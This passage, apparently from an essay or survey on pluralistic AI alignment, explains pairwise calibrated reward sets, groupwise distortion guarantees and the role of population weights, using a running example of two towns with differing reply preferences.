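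In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions instead of one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the original town's two replies, 20 equally weighted functions would be calibrated if 9 scored the secular reply higher and 11 scored the religious one higher. The developer trains a separate language model on each function, then either shows users several answers, lets them choose a model, or picks a model at random for each request.

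Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to one over the permitted average squared error. They build the set one function at a time, training each new function on the disagreement the others don't explain. On four datasets, two to four functions often matched the observed votes better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary reward model also predicts a percentage. The advantage of the set is that language models trained on its different functions can behave differently.

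Random selection preserves variety across many conversations, but each user receives only one reply. In the neighbouring town, 53% of B residents would get the reply they don't want. Proportionality is also a poor rule for factual questions, because a model should not repeat a mistake in proportion to how many people believe it.

The approach in the last row of the table avoids these losses by giving different groups different replies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for overlapping groups, with a guarantee for each one. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the worst-served group was 1.08 times as good as what the paper's method gave that group. Under Nash learning, the ratio was 1.28. The model has to know which groups a user belongs to when it answers, and adapting to those groups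 may reinforce the views their members already hold.

### What the rules still need from the weights

The proportional methods need inclusion weights as much as the ordinary loss does. Kim and colleagues take the population's vote shares as their input, and Halpern and colleagues define calibration for people drawn uniformly from the population. With the original pool's unweighted votes, both methods would train the model toward giving the secular reply 60% of the time instead of 45%. Pairwise calibration also needs several raters per pair, and with so few votes on each pair, the weighted shares are very noisy. If four A raters and one B rater judge a pair, the B rater has half the total weight.

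The rules marked "No" in the table can ignore group sizes, but they still need invariance within each group. Where invariance fails, correcting the error would require weights within the group, based on whatever distinguishes the recruits from its other members. A softer priority rule that combines population shares with concern for the worst-served needs weights both across and within groups.

All these rules also need someone to define the population, and in practice the developer does. The original town prefers response 2 and its neighbour prefers response 1. If the towns are the same size and the developer treats them as one population, the vote is tied. The residents can't define the population by voting, because someone must first decide who can vote.

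Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question" and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe building a small portfolio of models that together perform nearly as well as possible under a wide range of aggregation rules, so that decision-makers can compare them when choosing a rule. A developer could do the same for the choice of target population by training one model for each town and one for both, then showing the residents' representatives how the replies differ.
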